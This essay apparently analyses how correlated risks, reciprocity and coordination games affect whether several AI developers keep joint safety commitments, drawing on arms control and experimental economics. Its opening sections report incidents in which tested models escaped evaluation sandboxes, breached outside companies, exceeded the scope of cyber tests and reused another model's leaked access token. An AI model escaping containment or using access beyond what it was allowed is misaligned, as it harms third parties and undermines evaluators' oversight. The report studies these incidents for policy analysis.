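The companies' own accounts also connect the incidents to Irregular. Pardesi and colleagues report that Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given its model internet access, and that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had already disclosed. In a statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) also blamed a misconfiguration at Irregular, and said the firm had told it of related incidents at other laboratories from the same testing environment. Google's case happened in May but came to light last. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed in September that the breaches took place during an Irregular test. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was separate, and happened when its models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

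Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each in a different fictional scenario. Only one involved the mistaken company name, while all three involved an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. On Anthropic's evidence, the connection was the shared cause, and the mistaken name was one of several ways it could lead to harm.

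These incidents show that four developers had a common point of failure, but not that any of them broke a pledge. Someone judging each company's reliability who treated the breaches as four separate signs of carelessness would be counting much of the same evidence four times. The companies' own conduct still mattered. Anthropic acknowledged that closer monitoring and more thorough review, by both Anthropic and Irregular, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

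Contractors matter even more when the commitment itself requires hiring one, as the Accord does. Suppose, for illustration, that each auditor has a 0.05 chance of failing in a given year, that an auditor's failure causes all its clients to breach their commitments, and that nothing else can cause a breach. If all six companies share one auditor, the chance that all six comply is 0.95. If each hires its own, and the auditors fail independently, the chance is about 0.74. But if the agreement needs only five of the six to comply, separate auditors are slightly better, with a chance of about 0.97 compared with 0.95.

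Using separate auditors makes it much less likely that every company will be left without a working audit. The chance is 5% with one auditor and one in 64 million with six. In this example, an agreement that would collapse after any lapse would do better with one auditor, while an agreement that can tolerate a few lapses would do better with several.

When companies share a contractor, a fix the contractor makes also affects all of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of keeping them contained. That makes its tests safer for every client at once. OpenAI says Irregular also paused the evaluations involved. If several companies had promised to put each new model through those tests before release, the pause could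 have delayed or broken all of those promises at once.

Another test shows that a shared cause does not always fully explain why parties fail together. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the permitted scope of cyber tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that the institute identified a possible common cause: nobody had told the models exactly how they could use the internet. But OpenAI's model also reused a GitHub access token that the other laboratory's model had left public. Because one model's lapse had directly created an opportunity for the other, their behavior was not conditionally independent given their instructions. Even someone who knew those instructions would have learned something about OpenAI's model by watching the other one.

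## Commitments that respond to another party's conduct

AI developers can be linked by their reactions to one another as well as by shared causes, and some have written those reactions into policy. Anthropic promises more restraint when it is confident that its rivals are doing the same, while OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to loosen safeguards after a rival's careless release. A response rule expresses such a reaction as the probability that a party will comply, given what it sees another party do. No developer has published these probabilities, so those in the following examples are illustrative.

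### A chain of followers

Suppose that six companies decide in a fixed order, and each watches only the company just before it. The first complies with probability 0.9. Each later company complies with probability 0.95 if its predecessor complied, and 0.1 if its predecessor breached. All six comply only if the first does and the other five follow:

P(all six comply) = 0.9 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.70

The second company's overall compliance rate is an average over what the first might do: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865. The same step gives every later rate:

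next rate = 0.1 + 0.85 × previous rate

The six rates are therefore 0.90, 0.87, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.77. Multiplying them gives 0.32, less than half the true figure, because the product counts the same breaches several times. The sixth company's rate is only 0.77 mainly because a company earlier in the chain may have breached, and the other five rates already include that risk. If the fifth company complied, the sixth company's chance of complying is 0.95.

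The 0.1 chance that a company complies after the previous one breaches has no effect on the 0.70 chance that all six comply, because it applies only once the agreement has already failed. Raising it to 0.45 would make every company's compliance rate 0.9 but leave the chance that all six comply at 0.70. If the agreement needs only five of the six, the response to a breach does matter, because the agreement can survive one breach if the next company still complies. The chance of joint success is then 0.76 with the harsher response (0.1) and 0.84 with the milder one (0.45).

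A breach also reduces the other companies' compliance more the earlier it comes, and a breach by the sixth and last company has no effect on the others. If the first company breaches, on average only 1.2 of the other five comply, compared with 4.4 if it complies.

### "I will if you will"

In the chain, one party acts first without waiting for anyone. Suppose instead that two companies each promise to comply if and only if the other does. Both keep their promises if neither complies, so the promises rule out only the outcomes in which one company complies alone. The probability that both comply could still be anything from zero to one.

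Conditional promises can still secure cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other must choose between joint cooperation and joint defection, and so cooperates. But this works because the second player is free to choose. If both players have bound themselves to the same condition, neither is free to make the choice that would start cooperation.

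Real promises are less rigid. Suppose the two companies take turns reconsidering whether to comply, one each quarter. The company whose turn it is complies with probability 0.95 if the other is complying, and 0.1 if the other is in breach. Each decision depends on the one before it, as in the chain, but the sequence has no end.

After a decision to comply, the next decision is a breach with probability 0.05, so a run of compliant decisions lasts 20 decisions on average. After a breach, the next decision is to comply with probability 0.1, so a run of breaches lasts 10 on average. Over a long period, 20 of every 30 decisions are therefore to comply. Both companies are complying when the latest two decisions were both to comply, which is true after every decision in a compliant run except the first. Both are therefore complying after 19 of every 30 decisions, or 63% of the time.

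If the response to a breach falls from 0.1 to 0.01, runs of breaches last 100 decisions on average, and both companies comply only 19/120 of the time, or 16%. In general, if *a* is the chance of complying when the other company complies and *b* is the chance when it does not:

long-run share of time in which both comply = ab / (1 − a + b)

The response to a breach made no difference to the chance that all six companies in the chain complied, but here it makes a large one. Over enough quarters somebody will breach, and the long-run figure depends heavily on how quickly the pair recovers. These figures describe the distant future, however, and a pair that starts well may take years to get there:

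| Decisions made since the start | Response to a breach 0.1, both complying at the start | Response to a breach 0.1, both in breach at the start | Response to a breach 0.01, both complying at the start | Response to a breach 0.01, both in breach at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Long run | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

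At one decision a quarter, ten decisions take two and a half years. Over that period the unforgiving pair does nearly as well as the forgiving one if both start in compliance, and far worse if both start in breach. A forecaster judging an agreement with a short life therefore needs to know whether the parties were already complying when it began. If the success rule demands unbroken compliance, the response to a breach drops out again, and the chance of getting through ten decisions is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. (A false alarm, in which a company reacts to a breach that never happened, would lower the 0.95.)

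Dafoe and colleagues also argue that a set of unilateral conditional commitments can be equivalent to a single unconditional commitment that the parties make jointly. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each participating US state commits to award all its electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states make the same commitment. Once enough states have done so, the condition is met for all of them, and each must award its votes to that candidate.

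In the example, a state's condition depends on what other states have *committed* to do, which it can check before anyone has to act. This avoids the stalemate between the two companies. Anthropic's competitor-contingent promise depends on what rivals are actually doing, so two developers with that wording could each wait for the other. The word "enough" also needs a definite meaning, or the states could disagree about whether their duties had begun.

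The commitments must also bind. Dafoe and colleagues say that solving a commitment problem often takes a commitment device, such as a penalty for breaking the promise or a step that removes the option of breaking it. They add that a conditional commitment is usually harder for one party to construct alone than an unconditional one, probably because the party must bind itself to more complex behaviour. A voluntary policy that a company can rewrite, as Anthropic has done repeatedly, is a weak device. Even when every condition holds, the equivalence applies only to what the parties owe. Each could still fail to deliver, and a forecaster would have to estimate those chances as for any other agreement.

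Whether a group of companies all comply can depend on the exact conditions each one sets. Suppose that, of six companies, A complies unconditionally, B complies if at least one other company does, C if at least two others do, and so on up to F, which needs all five others. A's compliance leads B to comply, their compliance leads C to comply, and eventually all six do. If C needed three others instead of two, only A and B would comply, even though every company's condition would be met if all six were already complying. If B through F each needed all five others, only A would comply.

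### When restraint invites a breach

Other companies' restraint can also make a breach more attractive. If five of six companies hold back a product, the sixth has the market to itself. Anthropic described this temptation in June when it warned that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead. Economists call it free-riding when the party that breaches still benefits from everyone else's restraint.

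To see the effect, take the chain of six companies again, but let each later company comply with probability 0.7 if its predecessor complied and 0.95 if its predecessor breached. The table compares this with the original chain, in which companies tend to match their predecessors, and with companies that ignore each other:

| | Matching | No reaction | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of complying after compliance | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
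| Chance of complying after a breach | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Sixth company's compliance rate | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Product of the six rates | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| All six comply | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| At least five comply | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.59 |

With free-riding, multiplying the companies' individual compliance rates overestimates how often all six comply. The sixth company's rate of 0.76 includes occasions when it complied because its predecessor had breached, so joint compliance had already failed. The sixth company complies at almost the same rate under matching and free-riding, but all six comply 70% of the time under matching and 15% under free-riding.

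Free-riding can also produce the lower limit of 0.40 on the probability that six companies all comply when each has a compliance rate of 0.9. The companies reach that limit if each one breaches only when every company before it has complied. The six factors in the chain rule then fall from 0.90 to 0.80, and their product is 0.40.

A company may feel pressure to breach both when a rival breaches, because it could lose customers, and when a rival complies, because it could pull ahead. Whether the product is too high or too low depends on which pressure is stronger, and that probably differs from one promise to another. A company that breaks a pause while its rivals keep to it gains an obvious advantage. It is harder to see why Google would gain more from skipping an external audit just because Meta had hired an auditor, and Meta's example might make the omission more embarrassing.

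### Why a correlation cannot show who is reacting to whom

Suppose that a researcher has somehow observed companies A and B through many similar agreements and recorded how often each outcome occurred:

| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 0.4525 | 0.0475 |
| A breaches | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |

Companies A and B each complied half the time and acted alike in about 90% of cases, a correlation of 0.81. One explanation is that A decided first and B usually copied it, complying with probability 0.905 if A complied and 0.095 if A breached. The figures would be the same if B decided first and A copied B in the same way. They would also be the same if neither company looked at the other, but a government pressed both of them hard half the time, when each complied with probability 0.95, and ignored them the other half, when each complied with probability 0.05.

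These explanations lead to different forecasts if A now announces that it will comply whatever happens. The chance that B complies rises from 0.50 to about 0.91 if B has been copying A, but stays at 0.50 if A has been copying B or if the government drives both. More observations of the same kind would make the four numbers in the table more precise but would not show which explanation is right, because all three fit those numbers exactly.

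The model of calm and stressful years has the same ambiguity. In that model, news that company A had breached lowered the estimate for B from 0.90 to 0.64 because it suggested that the year was stressful. If a court order unrelated to the state of the industry had forced A to breach, the estimate for B should have stayed at 0.90. But a company that reacts to its rivals might respond to the breach whatever its cause.

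A researcher can also miss a reaction that exists. The earlier pair of companies, with response rules of 0.95 and 0.1, might instead decide simultaneously each quarter, each reacting to what the other did in the previous quarter. In the long run, each would comply two-thirds of the time and both would comply 44% of the time, exactly as if they were independent. The researcher can detect the link only by comparing one company's conduct with the other's a quarter later.

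The order of events is useful evidence of whether one company responded to another, but a shared pressure can also reach one company before another. OpenAI promised access for outside evaluators soon after Anthropic did in September 2026. If OpenAI was following Anthropic, the next company to adopt a new safeguard might also expect others to follow. If both were responding to the summer's incidents and to pressure from Congress, a company that acted in a quieter month might not be joined by any others.

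Better evidence would come from an event that changes one company's conduct for reasons unrelated to the others. For example, if a fire at one company's data centre delayed its next model by three months and its rivals then slowed down, the rivals would probably be reacting to the delay. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until January is a weaker test, because whatever persuaded Anthropic to wait may also be persuading its rivals.

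### Reciprocity in the laws of war

Wars provide a much larger record of how parties respond to each other's breaches when no higher authority reliably enforces the rules. In his 2007 article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow attributes compliance to agreements that warring states enforce on each other through reciprocity. He found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty.

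*The Laws of War as an International Institution*, a later book draft by Morrow (2009), gives detailed figures on how well each side in a war complied with the rules on issues such as chemical weapons, prisoners and civilians. According to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, the dataset covers all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion in 1899 to the Gulf War in 1991, and divides each war by pair of opponents and by nine issues. Morrow combined the gravity and frequency of violations to rate compliance on four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance.

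The main comparison has 1,066 cases, counting each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. The two sides were at the same level in 580 cases (54%) and more than one level apart in only 76. Based on how common each level was overall, they would have matched roughly a third of the time if each side's level were unrelated to its opponent's.

Some of this agreement arises without either side reacting to the other. States had their best record on chemical and biological weapons and their worst on the treatment of civilians. Even two armies that ignored each other would both tend to avoid poison gas and tend to harm civilians, so the issue is a shared cause of their conduct. The intensity of the war is another shared cause, since more intense wars had worse records.

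Morrow therefore used a statistical model to control for the issue, the intensity of the war, the balance of power and several other factors, and the link between the two sides' conduct remained. When both had ratified the treaty, an opponent's shift from full compliance to noncompliance worsened a state's own conduct by about one level, roughly the difference in compliance between the rules on chemical weapons and those on civilians. Responses were 28% to 162% stronger when both sides had ratified than in other cases.

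Another problem with that model is that each side's conduct may affect the other's. A researcher who uses Germany's violations to explain Britain's, when Britain's also help to explain Germany's, will overestimate reciprocity. In a companion chapter, Morrow addresses this with instrumental variables. He first predicts the opponent's conduct from other characteristics of the case, then uses the prediction in place of the actual conduct. Reciprocity was positive and statistically significant in all twelve versions of this analysis.

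The result makes it hard to dismiss reciprocity as a product of two-way causation alone. It would rule out a hidden shared cause only if the characteristics used to make the predictions were unrelated to that cause, and Morrow had few suitable characteristics to choose from. The data also rate each side's conduct over a whole war, so they cannot show, for each violation, which side was responding to the other. That would require a complete list of violations, which Morrow says would be wonderful for studying how reciprocity unfolds but impossible to collect even for a small set of cases.

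Cases in which both sides comply matter most for an agreement's success, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Each side may be holding back for fear of retaliation, or may simply not want to break the rule. Morrow acknowledges that the data cannot separate these explanations. But he finds that a state rarely kept complying while its opponent committed frequent, major violations, unless the state had little means of retaliating. This makes self-restraint alone less plausible as a general explanation, but it doesn't show how often the threat of retaliation deterred violations.

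Retaliation also tended to stay within the issue that provoked it. Morrow tested whether a side's unexpectedly bad conduct on one issue led its opponent to behave worse on another. Of 28 correlations between opponents across different issues, only five were significant even at the lenient 10% level, and two of those linked worse conduct by one side to better conduct by the other. A state's own conduct on one issue often predicted its conduct on others, with 15 of 28 correlations positive and significant. If AI companies behaved similarly, a company's own record on audits would be a better guide to how it would treat a pause than a rival's broken promise on audits, which would be of little use.

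A treaty may also encourage both sides to comply from the start. On issues where individual soldiers have little scope to commit violations, such as chemical weapons and conduct at sea, both sides complied fully in 57% of cases when both had ratified the treaty, compared with 37% when neither had. States that ratify may be more inclined to comply anyway, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the treaty. AI companies, unlike warring states, compete for customers under governments that can punish them, so these figures can't determine how the companies should respond to each other's breaches. But the wartime record is evidence that parties under strong competitive pressure often answer breaches with breaches, even if the response seldom matches the original.

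### The end of New START

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, shows how a mutual commitment can lapse without either side having to break it at the end. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no...* (2026), the two countries also inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons over the treaty's 15 years.

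Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own notifications but did not abandon the limits. The retaliation closely matched the original breach, much as in the wars Morrow studied.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reports that Vladimir Putin had proposed that both countries keep to its main provisions for another year, and that Donald Trump made no formal response. Russia then considered neither side bound. Putin had offered restraint in return for restraint, and because the United States did not take up the offer, both governments could abandon those provisions without breaking a promise. A forecaster could not have predicted the US response from the two countries'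 compliance rates under the treaty.

Even in this well-documented case, it is hard to tell how much one side was reacting to the other. Trump wrote on the day the treaty expired that it was "being grossly violated", which suggests a reaction to Russian conduct. But in the same post he called it badly negotiated, and the White House had told NPR that he wanted to involve China in arms control talks. If those were his real reasons, better Russian compliance might not have saved the treaty.

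Reuters reports that China refuses to negotiate because it has an estimated 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have around 4,000 each. If American restraint depends on a deal that includes China, joint restraint can be no more likely than China's agreement, however willing Russia is.

Some restraint continued after the treaty ended. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) said that Washington had declined dialogue under current conditions. In November, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the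 need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a statement sets no limit that either side could break.

Experts told Reuters that each country could deploy hundreds of warheads above the old limit within a couple of years. If both stay below it, each may be holding back because the other is, or both may be short of money or production capacity. If one country then decided to exceed the limit, that would be likely to change what the other does only in the first case.

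## Expectations about others, and why two parties differ from six

A response rule applies only once a party has seen what another party did, but companies often have to decide before then. A company choosing in November whether to delay a training run may not learn until spring whether its rivals delayed theirs, so it has to act on what it expects them to do.

In an assurance game, a party benefits from restraint only if the others restrain themselves too. Game theorists also call this game the stag hunt, after a story that Rousseau told in 1755. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter who trusts the others will stay, while one who doubts them may leave.

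Trust in the others can sustain restraint in an assurance game, but not in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player does better by defecting even if the other is certain to cooperate.

### The belief threshold

Suppose a company receives a payoff of 3 if every party complies, 0 if it complies but any other party doesn't, and 2 if it doesn't comply itself. (These numbers, like the 0.9, are illustrative.) If *q* is the chance that all the others comply, the company's average payoff is 3*q* if it complies and 2 if it doesn't, so it should comply if *q* is above 2/3. That 2/3 is its belief threshold, the lowest *q* at which complying is its best choice. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call an outcome *p*-dominant if each player's choice is best whenever that player believes the others will play their parts with probability at least *p*.

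In general:

belief threshold = (payoff for not complying − payoff for complying in vain) / (payoff if all comply − payoff for complying in vain)

The threshold rises with the loss from complying when others don't. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, ask whether you would take a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger takes a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. The threshold is 0.9, and they believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the stranger first.

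With a threshold of 2/3, a company's best choice depends on how many others there are and how their conduct is linked:

| Other parties, each 90% likely to comply | Chance that all of them comply | Average payoff from complying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 2.70 | Comply |
| Five, independent | 0.59 | 1.77 | Don't comply |
| Five, sharing calm and stressful years | 0.74 | 2.21 | Comply |

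The company expects the same compliance rate from each rival in all three rows. With three independent rivals, the chance that all of them comply would still clear the threshold, at 0.73, but with four it would fall just short, at 0.66. Five independent rivals would each need a compliance rate of about 0.92 to reach the threshold.

### Why the 0.9 can't be taken as fixed

How often companies comply may depend on what they expect of each other. Van Damme and Carlsson analyse a version of the stag hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare so tempting that he will chase it whatever the others do. Suppose each company likewise has a 0.1 chance of coming under pressure, such as a cash crisis, that would make it breach regardless. Otherwise, it complies if it expects enough of the others to comply.

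Two such companies can each have a compliance rate of 0.9. Each expects the other to comply with probability 0.9, which is above the threshold, so both comply unless the pressure arises. With six companies, the chance that the other five all comply is at most 0.59, which is below the threshold. Even a company under no pressure then does better by not complying, and since this is true of all six, their compliance rates fall from 0.9 to zero. A forecaster who multiplied the original rates would have estimated a 53% chance that the agreement holds, when the actual chance was zero.

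The pair's commitment can also fail. If each company expects the other to breach, both will, and both expectations will prove correct. A compliance rate of zero is therefore as consistent with the payoffs as a rate of 0.9.

Six companies that share calm and stressful years can sustain their compliance rates of 0.9 if none can tell which kind of year it is in. A company that can tell would comply only in calm years, because the probability that the other five all comply is 0.90 in calm years and at most 0.07 in stressful ones. If all six can tell, each company's compliance rate falls from 0.90 to 0.78, but joint success falls only from 0.72 to 0.71, because the agreement almost never held in stressful years anyway.

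Publishing an estimate can therefore affect the outcome. If six companies were complying because each put the chance that the others would comply at 0.74, a respected forecaster could end the agreement by persuading them that the true figure was 0.59.

The number of companies an agreement needs also matters. Suppose it needs five. If only five exist, each needs the other four to comply, and the chance of that is 0.66, just below the threshold. If there are six, each needs only four of the other five to comply, and the chance of that is 0.92 if they are independent. Adding a company makes the others less willing to comply if its compliance is essential, and more willing if the agreement can succeed without it.

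In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) find a similar effect when nobody knows exactly how many people might join. In their example, subscribing to a new platform for conversation in a foreign language is worthwhile if at least one other person subscribes. If the expected number of people who might join is below about 1.1, only enthusiasts join. If it is above about 6.4, everyone joins except the firmly sceptical. Between those figures, undecided people may all join or all stay out, depending on what they expect of each other.

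### Global games

In the pair of companies, too, the payoffs alone don't show which of the two outcomes will occur. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) offer a way to find out in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. They assume each player has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs, and call the result a global game.

Suppose two companies are unsure what not complying is worth, and each has its own estimate. The other payoffs remain 3 and 0. A company whose estimate is above 3 won't comply, because not complying looks better than joint restraint. A company whose estimate is just below 3 sees a nearly even chance that its rival's estimate is above 3, in which case the rival won't comply. This company's expected payoff from complying is therefore only about 1.5, so it won't comply either.

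The same reasoning applies to a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to 1.5, where an even chance that the rival complies is just enough to make complying worthwhile. The reasoning also works upward from zero. A company whose estimate is below zero will comply whatever its rival does, so one whose estimate is just above zero will comply too, and so on up to 1.5. Each company therefore complies if its estimate is below 1.5 and doesn't if it is above.

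Carlsson and van Damme prove that, in games with two players and two choices each, players make the *risk dominant* choice as the errors shrink towards zero. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the choice that would be best if the other player were equally likely to do either thing. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) extend the idea to very large groups, where each player acts as if the share of others who take part were equally likely to be anything from zero to one. Players can follow this rule without working through the layers of reasoning.

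For six companies that must all comply, van Damme and Carlsson's result implies a much lower cut-off. If a company's estimate is at the cut-off, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six. The other five all comply only if their estimates are all lower than that company's, which has a 1/6 chance. Complying is then worth 3 × 1/6, or 0.5, on average, so the companies comply only if not complying is worth less than 0.5.

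In the running example, not complying is worth 2, so neither the pair nor the six would comply. This is more pessimistic for the pair than the earlier result, which showed only that a rate of 0.9 could sustain itself once each company expected it. Joint restraint would be better for all six whenever not complying is worth less than 3, but they achieve it only when not complying is worth less than 0.5.

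If the companies' estimates are accurate, they will nearly always fall on the same side of the cut-off, so the companies switch together. A rise in the value of not complying from 0.45 to 0.55 could end compliance at all six at once. An observer might think one breach had set off the others, although no company had seen another's breach. Years of good compliance before the rise would not help anyone predict the breaches.

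This result depends on the companies being uncertain about something they have in common. Suppose each company faces its own independent pressure, as in the story of the tempting hare. Six companies can then keep complying even if not complying is worth 2, provided each has less than about an 8% chance of facing that pressure. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of uncertainty to assume depends on the context. AI companies probably face both kinds, since they share a market but have separate finances.

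Public information can also change the result. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, note the criticism that public signals such as market prices can help players coordinate, which makes more than one outcome possible again. In their earlier survey, they argue that public news can have an outsized effect because everyone who hears it knows that others have too. An essay by Amodei that every rival reads may therefore change what the companies expect of each other more than the same words sent in six private letters.

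Promises are a weaker kind of evidence. Morris and Shin discuss two players who can talk before choosing whether to take part. If each gains from the other's participation only when it also takes part, both can honestly share what they know and reach the best outcome. But if each gains either way, each has a reason to encourage the other even when it plans to stay out. An AI company may well benefit from a rival's pause while it keeps training, so its support for a pause is not strong evidence that it will join one.

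### What happened when people played the game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested a version of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Students in groups of 14 to 16 could not talk to each other, and each chose a number from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

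Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects the others to choose between the same two numbers. Choosing 7 is better if the student believes the chance that all the others will choose 7 is above 1/2. With one partner, that means thinking the partner is more likely than not to choose 7. With fifteen others acting independently, each would have to be more than 95% likely to choose it.

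Large groups failed to sustain high effort, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1, the lowest level. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but their recent success didn't keep them choosing high numbers once doing so became risky again.

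Some of the same students then played in pairs. When the partners stayed the same, 90% of the students reached the highest level within seven rounds, even though they had just watched a large group fail. Choices showed no clear trend when partners changed every round. Fixed pairs may therefore succeed partly because each player can influence the same person's later choices, an advantage that AI companies with long-standing rivals would share.

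Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), combines these results with those of several similar experiments. The figures below show the lowest choice in each group in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one person chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

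Groups of six did far worse than pairs, and even a third person made a large difference. But the stakes were small, and the participants couldn't talk or sign anything. Weber notes that other experiments found communication helpful in small groups, while large groups still had difficulty. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict how often six AI companies would fail, but they are good evidence that success with one partner doesn't carry over to five.

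The rule for success may matter more than the number of people. In other experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, which Crawford also describes, groups of nine had payoffs that depended on the median choice instead of the lowest. With minor exceptions, those groups stayed at the median of their first round, and none collapsed to 1. One doubtful person can lower a minimum but has little effect on a median, so an agreement that needs only a majority to comply should be less fragile than one that needs everyone.

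### Growing an agreement slowly

Weber tested whether a large group could succeed by starting as a small one. All five groups that began with 12 students fell to the lowest level. In other sessions, two students played for several rounds before others joined, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine of these sessions, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round. Three of these nine groups kept everyone at 7 as they grew to 12. Two others held a minimum of at least 3 for some time at full size, and the remaining four ended at 1.

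In three more sessions, newcomers couldn't see the earlier results, and all three groups had fallen to the lowest level by the time they had eight members. So slow growth seems to help only if newcomers know that the existing members have cooperated, and even then it often fails. The study compared few groups, and when Weber treated each group as a single observation, the advantage over groups that started large was only weakly significant.

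In a later experiment by Weber, a manager decided how fast the group should grow. All four managers expanded too quickly at first, and cooperation declined. Two started again, expanded their groups more slowly, and brought all 12 people to a minimum of 6 or 7.

The White House Accord began with six developers, but an AI agreement could begin with two and admit others once it had a visible record of compliance. Weber's pairs, however, could earn the full reward for cooperating from the first round, without waiting for anyone else to join. Two companies that shared audit results might benefit straight away too, whereas two that paused while four others went on training might only fall behind. Slow growth is therefore better suited to commitments that are useful to a small group than to a pause that needs everyone.

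### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A threshold pledge lets parties promise restraint without having to act until enough others have joined. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes one for individual researchers instead of companies. Each signatory would agree to stop work on advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every leading laboratory signed. The proposal leaves both numbers open and provisionally lists seven leading laboratories, including the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

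Signatories would give their real names, which would stay confidential unless the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would publish the number of signatures from each laboratory without naming them. The proposal states that it has no risk-free way to verify where people work without alerting their employers. Researchers could also lose their jobs by walking out, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

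Suppose six companies face the earlier payoffs of 3, 0 and 2 and are offered a pledge that takes effect only if all six sign. Each gets 3 if all sign and comply, and still gets 2 if any company refuses to sign. A company that trusts signatories to keep their word can't lose by signing, however unlikely it thinks the others are to join, because it won't have to act alone if they refuse.

It doesn't remove the risk of a later breach. Once the pledge takes effect, each company again receives 0 if it complies and another doesn't. If each of the five others independently has a 90% chance of complying, a company that complies receives 1.77 on average, less than the 2 it would receive by not complying. Six signatures may make the companies more confident in each other, but only if signing is evidence of who will comply. A company that wanted its rivals to pause would have a reason to sign even if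 it planned to cheat.

The researchers' pledge takes effect only if all seven laboratories reach *N* signatures, so its trigger is also a joint event. If each laboratory had a 90% chance of reaching *N*, independently of the others, the pledge would have only a 48% chance of taking effect. Published totals could raise that chance by encouraging researchers elsewhere to sign. They could also make signatories nervous as the threshold approached, and the proposal would probably let people withdraw if their circumstances changed. Requiring signatures from every laboratory reassures researchers that their rivals won't carry on at full strength, but it also means that one laboratory with too few signatures can prevent the pledge from taking effect.

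### Is the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

This analysis assumes that companies would want to comply if they trusted the others to, which may not be true. The payoffs used so far give a company 2 for not complying whatever the others do, but a company probably gains most from breaking a pause when everyone else is keeping it. If the payoff for a breach is 2.5 when all the others comply, and still 2 when they don't, the belief threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.80. If it is 2.8, the threshold is 0.91, so a compliance rate of 0.9 is too low even with a single rival. If it is above 3, a company does better by breaching even when it is certain the others will comply, and the two-company game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

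Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race between two developers in which either kind of game can arise. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but loses its gains if a disaster occurs, which happens with probability *r*. Leaving aside what the developers earn or spend along the way, and counting an equal share of the prize as 1, the payoffs to one developer are:

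| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *r*) | *s*(1 − *r*) |

Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 1/3, both developers do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Between 1/3 and 2/3, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 2/3, they are in an assurance game, because a developer whose rival is safe would rather be safe too. Even then, developers in the model tend to copy whichever strategy has done better, and the population settles on unsafe work if the risk is below 7/9. Safety becomes risk dominant at 7/9, and risk dominance is also the test in a global game.

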